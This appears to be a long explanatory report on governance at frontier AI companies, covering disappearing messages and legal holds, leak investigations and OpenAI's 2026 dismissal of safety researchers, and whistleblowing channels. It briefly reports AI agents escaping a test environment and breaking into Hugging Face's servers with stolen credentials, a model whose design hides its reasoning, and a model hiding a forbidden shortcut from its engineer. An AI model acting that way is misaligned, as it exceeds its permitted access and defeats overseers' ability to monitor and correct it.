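| 2 | A manager writes, "Keep the run going. We'll look at this next week." | Everything |
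| 5 | The other company asks who attacked it and says it has hired lawyers. | Everything |
| 8–9 | The timer erases the messages from days 1 and 2. | Messages from day 3 onward |
| 10 | The AI company issues a legal hold, and the team turns the timer off. | Messages from day 4 onward, and some from day 3 |
| 11–17 | Older messages continue to disappear. | Only messages sent after the team turned the timer off |

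As the last row shows, turning off the timer in Signal affects only new messages, so everything the team sent before the change still disappears on schedule. Unless somebody copies the remaining messages on day 10, the company will have lost all of them by day 17 despite the hold. Signal can't supply copies. The company can still use server logs to see what the model did, but not who decided to keep it running.

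The manager's message disappears on day 9, before the hold. The company is still likely to be held responsible for losing it, because the letter on day 5 made a lawsuit foreseeable and the company had four days to save the message. Without that letter, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect a dispute before day 10, but the argument would be weak because a break-in at another company tends to bring lawyers or the police.

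Messages lost after day 10 are much harder to excuse. The company answers to the court for them even if employees used their own phones, as long as it had the power to get the messages. It may discipline an employee who ignored a clear hold, but the Google rulings suggest that it can't just send a notice and blame whoever misunderstood it. If the manager read the letter on day 5 and then shortened the timer to one day, a judge could easily conclude that he meant to destroy evidence.

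### Three policies

A company can ban encrypted and disappearing-message apps for work. A ban is easy to understand, and if employees follow it, the company knows where to find its records. But employees can break a ban without the company noticing. The banks' staff used personal phones despite the bans, so the banks had neither the records nor an accurate idea of what was missing. A broad ban may also make employees afraid to use Signal to contact a lawyer or a regulator, so the policy needs to state that it covers company business and not protected reports.

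A company can instead permit the apps and use software that saves a copy of the messages to company storage. This suits executives who travel or deal with outsiders who insist on Signal. But the archive is a tempting target for hackers because it holds the conversations that people most wanted to protect, all in one place. In May 2025 a hacker took data from TeleMessage, which sold modified versions of Signal and other apps that archived chats for customers including US government agencies. Staff who want to discuss a problem they have with their manager will also avoid an app that gives the company a copy.

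The loosest option is to permit disappearing messages for anything that isn't a business record, such as "I'm running ten minutes late". This matches how people behave and keeps trivia out of the archive. It fails because a chat about lunch can turn into one about a failed test, and nobody moves it to another app. It also leaves each employee to judge what might matter in a future lawsuit, which Donato faulted Google for doing.

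For a frontier AI company, the best arrangement is probably to allow disappearing messages for logistics and require staff to discuss models, tests and release decisions on a company system that keeps messages for a fixed period, perhaps two years. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recommends building controls that can pause deletion for a particular group, and writing legal holds that explain to teams how to use those controls, because ordinary holds miss disappearing data.

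The company should also preserve records as soon as a serious incident happens, even if its lawyers don't yet expect a lawsuit. In the example, the team would have moved to a permanent channel on day 1 and copied anything already in the Signal group. The company's own investigators, who need to know why the model kept running whether or not anyone sues, could then have read the manager's instruction from day 2. The rule must cover executives' phones too, because the people who can order a run to continue often set their messages to disappear soonest.

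## Investigating a suspected leak

When a company's secret appears in a news article, its investigators have to work backward from the published fact to the people who knew it to find the leaker. After one such search, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026. The company and the three still disagree about the dismissed employees' actions.

### How investigators trace a leak

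Investigators usually start with the access records for a restricted folder. If 60 people opened a leaked document and ten of them first opened it after the article appeared, 50 suspects remain. The leaker may not be among the 50, because the records don't include anyone who read the document over a colleague's shoulder or heard about it at lunch.

A company can also make the next leak traceable by sending each person a slightly different copy of a memo. A test might "begin" on Monday in one copy and "start" on Monday in another. Each two-way choice doubles the number of distinct copies, so thirteen choices produce 8,192, enough for a company of 5,000 people. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences.

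Varying the wording of each copy of a memo works best for tracing a leak when a journalist prints the whole text. If eight two-way wording choices distinguish 256 copies, a quoted passage containing only three of those choices matches 32 copies, and a paraphrase could match any of them. Two recipients can also compare their copies and mix the wording, which may reproduce a third person's version and falsely implicate that person. The company can reduce this risk by using 16 wording choices instead of eight. The 256 copies would then use only one in every 256 possible patterns, so a mixture would probably match none of them. Even an exact match identifies only the copy, because someone other than its recipient may have photographed it on an unattended screen.

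Companies can also use software to monitor staff for signs of leaking, such as large downloads or frequent contact with outsiders. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom leak. Its software catches 90 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average it will flag four or five leakers and about 50 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags are leakers. A manager who hears that the software "catches 90 percent of leakers" could easily assume that a flagged employee is 90 percent likely to be guilty.

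The same screen is much more useful on a short list. If 40 people had access to the leaked document and exactly one of them leaked it, about 70 percent of flags would be correct. A second screen helps too, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A screen for outside contacts will flag someone whose job is to work with outside evaluators, and so will a screen for encrypted apps or for people who open test results from several projects.

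### From the Hugging Face hack to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had six days of access, which critics thought was too little, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). METR published its report in late August. The report described the investigation as "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

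Two of the three people OpenAI later dismissed had worked on its side of this investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company and that Mikita Balesni also took part. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. The three later wrote that she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, after the hack, more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

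On September 1 The Information published its article about Astra, the OpenAI model whose design improved performance but revealed less of the model's reasoning. Free Press Journal, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. That month its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher known for his work at Redwood Research, reportedly with disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs.

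While OpenAI was investigating its own staff over the suspected leak, Sam Altman said on September 12 that the company would follow Anthropic in opening up further to outside safety evaluators.

OpenAI dismissed the three in the week of September 28. Free Press Journal gives the date as October 1, the day The Wall Street Journal broke the news, but Korbak and OpenAI, writing on October 8 and 9, both said only "last week." Korbak said the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him. "A security guard took my badge and walked me out of the building," he wrote.

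OpenAI's first public statement said that the employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, relayed a Bloomberg source's allegation that they had given details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

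The three replied on October 8 with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They denied mishandling information and wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with those outside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify cutting off METR or limiting what auditors could see.

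An OpenAI research leader had already answered some of this in an internal memo on October 7. The leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations, but wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On October 9 OpenAI said in a public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

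Two weeks later, on October 23, The Wall Street Journal published a longer account of the phone requests and Signal chats. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as people who had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

### The two sides on each allegation

OpenAI talks about the three together, but they describe quite different accusations. Their answers in the table come from the letter and their posts on X, as reported by Forlini, NPR and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

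| Allegation | The employees' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking Astra's design to The Information | All three deny any involvement. | It reportedly began its inquiry because of the article. Its quoted statements don't name them as the source. |
| Passing model designs to Greenblatt | They deny breaking any rules, and Balesni says he never shared company intellectual property. Greenblatt also denies the allegation. | Its security team reportedly found that some of them had messaged him on Signal. |
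| Communicating improperly with METR | Korbak says OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, with no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. | It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. |
| Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Balesni says he heard this in his exit call. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. | It cites clear policies on sensitive information. |
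| Opening an executive's email | Wang says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that IT did not act on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes". | It says that the three violated policies more than once. |
| Retaliation for raising safety concerns | They call the stated reasons pretexts. | It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. |

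OpenAI's statements leave METR's role unclear. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it implied that sharing information with an outside evaluation group was part of the case when it said the misconduct went "beyond" such sharing. OpenAI may have meant that Korbak was allowed to talk to METR but told it too much. If so, the company has not publicly said what he should have left out.

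Press reports also differ on what kind of information was involved. Nolan cited Bloomberg's report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while The Wall Street Journal's account is about model designs. Details of OpenAI's computer systems would help a hacker but tell a safety researcher very little about Astra. To judge whether anyone can still monitor the model, a safety researcher would need a description of how Astra hides more of its reasoning, which would also help a competitor. OpenAI had already let Redwood see records of the Hugging Face hack, but that permission would not automatically have covered a new model's design.

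OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke, and it did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked. It also has not published the information it says they mishandled. It may have good reasons for keeping that information private, but it could name the policies without revealing anything secret. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review that tested either side's account.

People who knew equally little drew different conclusions. Nolan quoted a congressman, Greg Casar, who said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". She also quoted Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who withheld judgment because he didn't know what information the employees had shared or with whom. The Wall Street Journal has since named Greenblatt, but the information remains secret, so Bullock's caution still makes sense.

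### Why the timing does not prove motive

The timing could fit either retaliation or a leak investigation. All three posted on X in September about pacing or other safety concerns, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny relayed, and OpenAI dismissed them within weeks. The Information's article also appeared at the start of September, and a company that had just lost control of a valuable design would probably have looked for the source whatever its staff were posting.

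The three employees' work could also explain the timing without any retaliation. People who investigate failures and deal with outside evaluators have more reason than most employees to worry publicly about safety, and more chances to break rules about sharing information. Even if OpenAI enforced its rules fairly and without regard to anyone's opinions, it would catch a disproportionate number of outspoken safety staff.

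OpenAI's security team had already begun questioning the three when the company found the hidden recorder in its executive conference room on September 30. The discovery gave OpenAI another reason to worry about leaks, but it can't have prompted the inquiry. It could at most have made managers less forgiving at the end.

Evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees would help more than dates. If it had only warned a product engineer who sent similar design details to a friend, the dismissals would look much more like punishment for outspokenness. If it had dismissed him too, the retaliation claim would be weaker. Such evidence would have to come from OpenAI's personnel records, perhaps through a lawsuit.

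OpenAI could also have had more than one motive. Managers might search a critic's phone more readily than a popular engineer's and then find a real violation on it. In that case OpenAI and the employee would both be right, since he would have broken a rule and also lost his job because of his views.

OpenAI has not used the dismissals to keep out all outside auditors, as some had feared. In November the company announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards. The dismissals may still have made the remaining researchers afraid to answer questions from outside colleagues, even if they welcome official auditors.

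### Other accusations of leaking

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Information reported. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive material first, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

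Aschenbrenner thought the real trouble had started with another document, a memo he had written warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and methods from espionage, especially by China. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He also said that in interviews before his dismissal, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. He told Patel that OpenAI had said the memo was why it fired him over the leak instead of warning him. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

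Much less is public about Izmailov, so Aschenbrenner's account shouldn't be assumed to apply to him. But Aschenbrenner's case resembles the 2026 dismissals. An employee says he removed the secrets from a document before showing it to outsiders, and the company says he shared something confidential. Readers can't tell who is right without seeing the document. A neutral reviewer who could compare it with the policy might be able to settle the dispute quickly.

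Another accusation arose at Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, as an employee moved to a competitor. Fortune (2026), citing the publication Core Memory, reported that Mira Murati, who had founded the company after leaving OpenAI, told her staff that it had dismissed cofounder Barret Zoph for "unethical conduct". An anonymous source told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but Wired could not verify the claim.

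OpenAI hired Zoph at once, and its executive Fidji Simo gave her staff a different account of his departure. According to her memo, Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and she dismissed him on Wednesday. Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. Murati might have discovered misconduct while Zoph was preparing to leave, or she might have been quicker to see it once she knew he was going. Each company had a reason to favor its own account, since Thinking Machines had lost a cofounder and OpenAI had just hired him.

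A lawsuit forces an accuser to be more specific. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI accused him of copying confidential files to a personal device and said in its complaint that, at a meeting with the company, he had admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These are xAI's allegations, and the temporary order doesn't decide whether they are true. But Li knew which files xAI said he had taken and when, and he could respond before an independent judge. Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most suspected leaks, so any similar protection for an employee has to come from the company's own procedure.

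### What a fair inquiry requires

A fair inquiry can still reach the wrong answer, but it should give an innocent person a reasonable chance to show that the company has made a mistake. That requires at least a rule she could have known about, a limited search, an impartial decision-maker, stated reasons and an appeal.

#### A rule written beforehand

An employee can follow a rule only if it existed when she acted and was clear enough to apply. The rule "Do not share sensitive information outside established procedures" doesn't help someone whose job is to share information with auditors. A useful rule might let her give named evaluators the results of safety tests, forbid her to send design documents without written approval, and identify someone who can give that approval within a day.

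OpenAI says its policies were clear. The open letter says policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", and that Korbak believed he was following the company's policies and norms. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a clear general ban on disclosing secrets but had not finished the rules for an unprecedented outside audit. The outcome for Korbak would then depend on which rules covered his conversations. OpenAI could show a neutral reviewer the text of each policy and the date staff received it.

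Wang's case depends less on new rules, since employees generally know not to read an executive's email without a reason. It depends more on whether she asked IT to remove her access and how quickly she reported opening the message. Her request and her report to the executive should both be dated, so OpenAI could check most of what she says without examining her phone.

#### A limited phone search

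An employee may agree to unlock her personal phone for a security officer because refusing would look guilty, even though the phone may hold medical messages, a colleague's confidential complaint and a conversation with a lawyer. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to disclose personal messages, but it lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. This exception supports a request for one conversation much more clearly than a search of the whole phone.

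A fair search would specify the contact, the dates and the suspected leak in advance. A company could ask an outside lawyer to look only at messages between the employee and one researcher from August 15 to September 1, with the employee present, and to report only the relevant ones. If the lawyer saw that the employee had also contacted a regulator, he would not tell the company. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI asked first for unlocked phones and then for Signal chats, which suggests a broad request. The account doesn't establish how much the security team looked at.

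Disappearing messages make such a search less useful. Investigators may learn only who the contact was and that the timer was on.

The disappearing-message timer is weak evidence of leaking. Suppose 80 percent of leakers use one when they talk to outside researchers, but so do 60 percent of innocent staff, because security advisers recommend it. If investigators thought an employee had a 10 percent chance of being the leaker, finding the timer should raise their estimate only to about 13 percent. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence, such as messages that survived or records from its own systems, but it has not made any such evidence public.

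#### A decision-maker outside the dispute

The person who decides whether someone leaked should have nothing to gain from the answer. An executive who approved Astra's design might want to blame whoever embarrassed the project, while a board member who supported the accused researcher's work might want to protect him. The second conflict of interest could arise in Balesni's case, because the open letter says board members and executives supported his work on monitoring.

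Security staff can collect the evidence, but they shouldn't also decide what it means, since they may feel pressure to show that a long search succeeded. A company could give the decision to an outside lawyer or a board member who had no part in the project, with help from a technical expert who can tell a harmless description of a model from a valuable one. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. That doesn't establish who made the decision, and OpenAI could say who did without disclosing any secrets.

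#### Stated reasons

An employee suspected of a leak needs to know what she allegedly shared, with whom, when, and which rule this broke. An accusation of "a breach of trust" gives her nothing specific to answer. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. If his account is accurate, the inquiry did not meet this requirement, even if OpenAI had strong evidence against him.

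Companies have reasons to keep the letter brief, since a detailed one can become evidence in a lawsuit and might reveal how investigators traced the leak. But the letter can describe the offense without describing the method. A company could write, "On August 20 you sent a document about the model's architecture to a person whom the policy did not authorize to receive it." This reveals little about which logs or wording changes identified the employee, and if she did send the document, she already knows what was secret in it.

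Colleagues need a shorter explanation so they know what is allowed. OpenAI could tell its staff that they can be dismissed for sending unreleased design details to an unapproved person, but not for discussing approved test results with METR. Otherwise they have only Wang's warning that they "could be next, without being told why".

#### An appeal

An appeal lets someone other than the first decision-maker notice a mistake, such as an IT request that nobody checked. It works best before the dismissal becomes final, because a company that has publicly announced an employee's misconduct will find it embarrassing to reverse the decision.

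The company can suspend the employee's access on the first day and keep paying her salary while someone reviews the evidence, so that a spy could not use the extra weeks to steal more. For an engineer who earns $300,000 a year, four weeks of salary is about $23,000. Ten such suspensions a year would cost about $230,000, which is small for a company that pays its staff millions of dollars in shares.

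The open letter of October 8 served partly as an appeal, since it put the employees' answers before OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But the employees sent it after losing their jobs, and Korbak and Balesni wrote without knowing exactly what they were alleged to have shared. The committee could still ask an independent reviewer to read the surviving messages, compare them with the policies in force at the time, and report whether each person broke a rule. It could publish the three short answers without revealing anything about Astra's design.

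## Running an internal channel for concerns

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote to a board committee after losing their jobs. An internal channel lets employees send such a warning while they still work at the company and can help fix the problem. They can also include confidential details, such as a full description of an unreleased model, because everyone who reads the report must already keep the company's information confidential.

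### The parts of a channel

Suppose the engineer who caught her model hiding a forbidden shortcut wants to go beyond her manager. In a working channel, her report would go through eight stages:

1. She checks whether the rules cover her concern. The model's deception may break no law and no company policy, so the channel has to accept dangers as well as violations.
2. She chooses whom to tell. She needs at least one recipient outside her own chain of managers, and a board member in case her complaint concerns the chief executive.
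3. She decides whether to give her name. A good anonymous system lets investigators send her questions without learning who she is. Otherwise they may have to drop a report that leaves out one important detail.
4. Someone with no stake in the launch investigates, with help from an expert who can interpret the test results.
5. The investigator works to deadlines, such as two days to confirm receipt and 30 days to report progress. If the launch is three weeks away, 30 days is too slow, so urgent reports need a faster track.
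6. The company tells her what it found and what it will change.
7. If she thinks the answer is wrong, she can appeal to a board committee that has the power to delay the launch.
8. The company protects her from retaliation. It could require someone outside her department to approve any dismissal or demotion during the following year.

Anonymity is hard to provide in a restricted project. If only five people ran a test, their manager can guess who reported a concern about it, however good the reporting software is. An investigator can make guessing harder by asking several projects for the same kind of results at once.

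### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies for an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and for freedom to go public if that channel failed. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

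It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
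3. They will support open criticism and let these people raise such concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

One objection to an open-ended right to disclose is that it would expose trade secrets. An employee who decides that the internal process has failed could publish a training method along with her warning. She might be wrong about the danger, and the company could not make the method secret again. OpenAI still rejects such a right. The statement accompanying its current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which OpenAI's confidentiality agreements forbid except in legally protected disclosures. The statement cites US national security as a reason.

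The signers had anticipated the objection. Their third principle protects trade secrets. The fourth allows people to publish confidential information only as a last resort, and the signers accepted that nobody should release more of it than necessary. They also agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. A company worried about public disclosure can therefore make it much rarer by building a good channel.

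This answer leaves open who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. A company would nearly always call its own channel adequate, but an employee whose report the company had rejected might call it a failure. The independent organization in the second principle could decide, but under the letter its only role is to receive concerns.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, AIWI (2025) launched a campaign for other frontier companies to publish theirs, since none had. Anthropic published one that December, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version in January 2026.

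The two policies differ most in scope. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers both misconduct and AI safety. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic updated its whistleblowing policy in early 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed the newer version.

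| Part of the channel | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An unpublished policy covers breaches of law and other company rules. |
| To whom | For misconduct, a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an "Integrity Line". For safety concerns, normal business channels, Compliance or the Integrity Line. | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer (2025 version) |
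| Anonymity | Yes, with anonymous replies through the Integrity Line | Yes, through NAVEX, a reporting tool |
| Who examines the report | An investigation team for misconduct. Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns. | The 2025 version sends reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deadlines and feedback | For misconduct, confirmation within two business days and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, notice when the review ends. | No credit in the index for a deadline on either |
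| Appeal | None stated | No credit in the index |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with penalties up to dismissal | Forbidden |
| Checks on the channel itself | None stated | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI's policy accepts a much wider range of safety concerns than Anthropic's published policy does, but it treats them less formally than misconduct. It states its two-day and 30-day limits only in the instructions for misconduct, and it says that a safety review is not a formal investigation. The review covers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether they decided well. If executives had seen the engineer's results and chosen to launch anyway, Compliance could truthfully tell her that the process had worked.

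OpenAI has a reasonable case for this approach, because compliance officers are rarely qualified to overrule researchers about a model. But the approach also makes an appeal to the board more important, and under the policy it is Compliance that may escalate a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Intentionally breaking a safety policy is misconduct, so a report of it would get the fuller process.

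AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new version the most comprehensive policy from any frontier company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It counted the deadlines as a major improvement but didn't mention that they apply to misconduct. It also found no way to appeal, no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no binding language that makes the promise against retaliation enforceable beyond existing legal requirements.

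Anthropic's narrower scope creates a different problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that a proposed law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies if it protected only people who report breaches of those policies. Similarly, if Anthropic weakens a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can no longer report violations of the old standard as breaches. The Future of Life Institute criticized version 3.0 of that policy for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's unpublished policy may cover some of the gap, and its 2026 update lets staff ask informally whether something counts as a violation.

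OpenAI's policy also lists leaks to the media, "mishandling restricted data" and using unauthorized communication channels among the misconduct that staff should report. A company needs to hear about leaks, but an engineer who asked a colleague for advice over Signal before filing a safety report might fear that the same Compliance team would receive a report about her. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating that it will not open a leak investigation into someone because of their safety report or the questions they asked before filing it.

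### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large US developers have published less. Google's code of conduct names channels for concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google said its internal policies cover misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public, as well as pressure to suppress safety concerns. OpenAI did not select misleading statements when it answered the same question.

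Meta summarizes its whistleblower policy in a public code of conduct but keeps the policy itself internal. By June 2026 it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework, with an option to report anonymously. xAI has not published a whistleblower policy. It has said that its employees are protected when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, and in 2025 it told the institute that its internal policy covers violations of laws and regulations. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

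### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The index, published in July 2026, uses three indicators for whistleblowing. One sorts companies by whether they have made public nothing, fragments of their policy or the full policy, with a further level for those that publish results such as the number of reports. Another rates the policy's quality by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10, based on international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Features with no available information score 0. The third covers conduct, such as past cases, the use of non-disparagement clauses and how leaders treat critics. Its example of good practice is a company where at least 70 percent of surveyed staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and where there has been no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

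Outside experts then give each company a single grade for "governance and accountability", which covers its legal structure as well as whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. One of the seven experts on the index's panel, Stuart Russell, had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter.

The policy quality scores are more specific:

| Dimension, out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
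|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. A score of 0 can mean that a company has no policy or that it told nobody about one.

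The small differences among the top three companies' scores shouldn't carry much weight. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way contact, although its policy offers it. Full marks on that item would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google earned many of its points from survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read, and the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims.

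A company with a decent policy score can also treat its critics harshly. Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, to arbitration over a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. According to the index, such enforcement undermines Meta's otherwise reasonable policy.

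### What the companies argued to lawmakers

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The argument has some force when a law protects disclosures to the press. It is weaker for reports to a regulator that can keep them confidential, and weakest for a duty to run an internal channel, because reports made through the channel stay inside the company.

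Companies' positions on whistleblowing have varied and changed over time. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that included whistleblower protections. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. AIWI has not named the company, so the letter cannot be attributed to any of the firms in the table.

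### Whether staff know and trust their channels

There is much less evidence about what employees think of these channels than about the policies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a study in which 82 percent of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns in meetings, and attributed their silence to fear for their reputations. But "AI workers" could include people who build chatbots for shops, so the figure can't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who keeps quiet in a meeting may also still be willing to file an anonymous report.

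AIWI worked with Coventry University to develop a survey for insiders, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. The survey does not track IP addresses, and it stores contact details separately from answers. This protects people who would be afraid to answer their employer's survey. But the percentages are hard to interpret because participants choose to take part.

Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its channel. If 30 percent of them answer a survey, but only 5 percent of the other 800 do, the respondents will be 60 people who distrust the channel and 40 who trust it. Anyone who generalized from these answers would conclude that 60 percent of staff distrust the channel, when the true figure is 20 percent. The survey would still show that at least 60 people distrust it, and their explanations might show the company what to fix. To estimate how common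 distrust is, the company would need to invite a random sample of employees and persuade most of them to answer.

AIWI examined six AI cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and each case led to some change there. Shane Jones, for example, raised concerns that Microsoft's image generator could create violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. The six cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because an employee whose company quietly fixes the problem has no reason to become a public whistleblower.

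Figures from outside the AI industry suggest that raising a concern internally carries a real risk of retaliation. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, cites data showing that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the US securities regulator had first tried to resolve the matter internally. AIWI reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the regulator documented involved people who had first reported internally.

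If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, 75 would have reported internally first and 25 would not. If 20 of the 100 suffered retaliation, 19 would come from the first group and one from the second, giving rates of about 25 percent and 4 percent. The real figures come from different sets of whistleblowers, so this sixfold difference is only a rough indication. Part of it also arises because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. That is a reason to offer anonymous channels, and it supports AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before making a serious report.

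Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The index identifies her as Ryan Beiermeister and the product as an erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Koch, who founded AIWI, and his coauthors argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this discourages the colleagues who remain.

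A channel can make these disputes easier to resolve by recording when someone raised a concern and tracking how the company treats her afterward. The index awards a point for at least 12 months of monitoring after an investigation, and none of the nine companies earned it. Under its policy, OpenAI may check on some people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. If it closed the engineer's case in March and she received an unexplained bad review in September, that check would have come too early to catch it.

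### Signs that a channel exists only on paper

If the channel receives no safety reports all year at a company with thousands of employees and models that regularly fail tests, staff are more likely to be unaware of the channel or distrust it than to have no concerns. They may also be resolving every concern with their managers, as OpenAI's policy encourages. A board member can check by asking 50 randomly chosen employees how they would report a danger if their manager ignored it. If most can't name the channel, the board can't take reassurance from the lack of reports.

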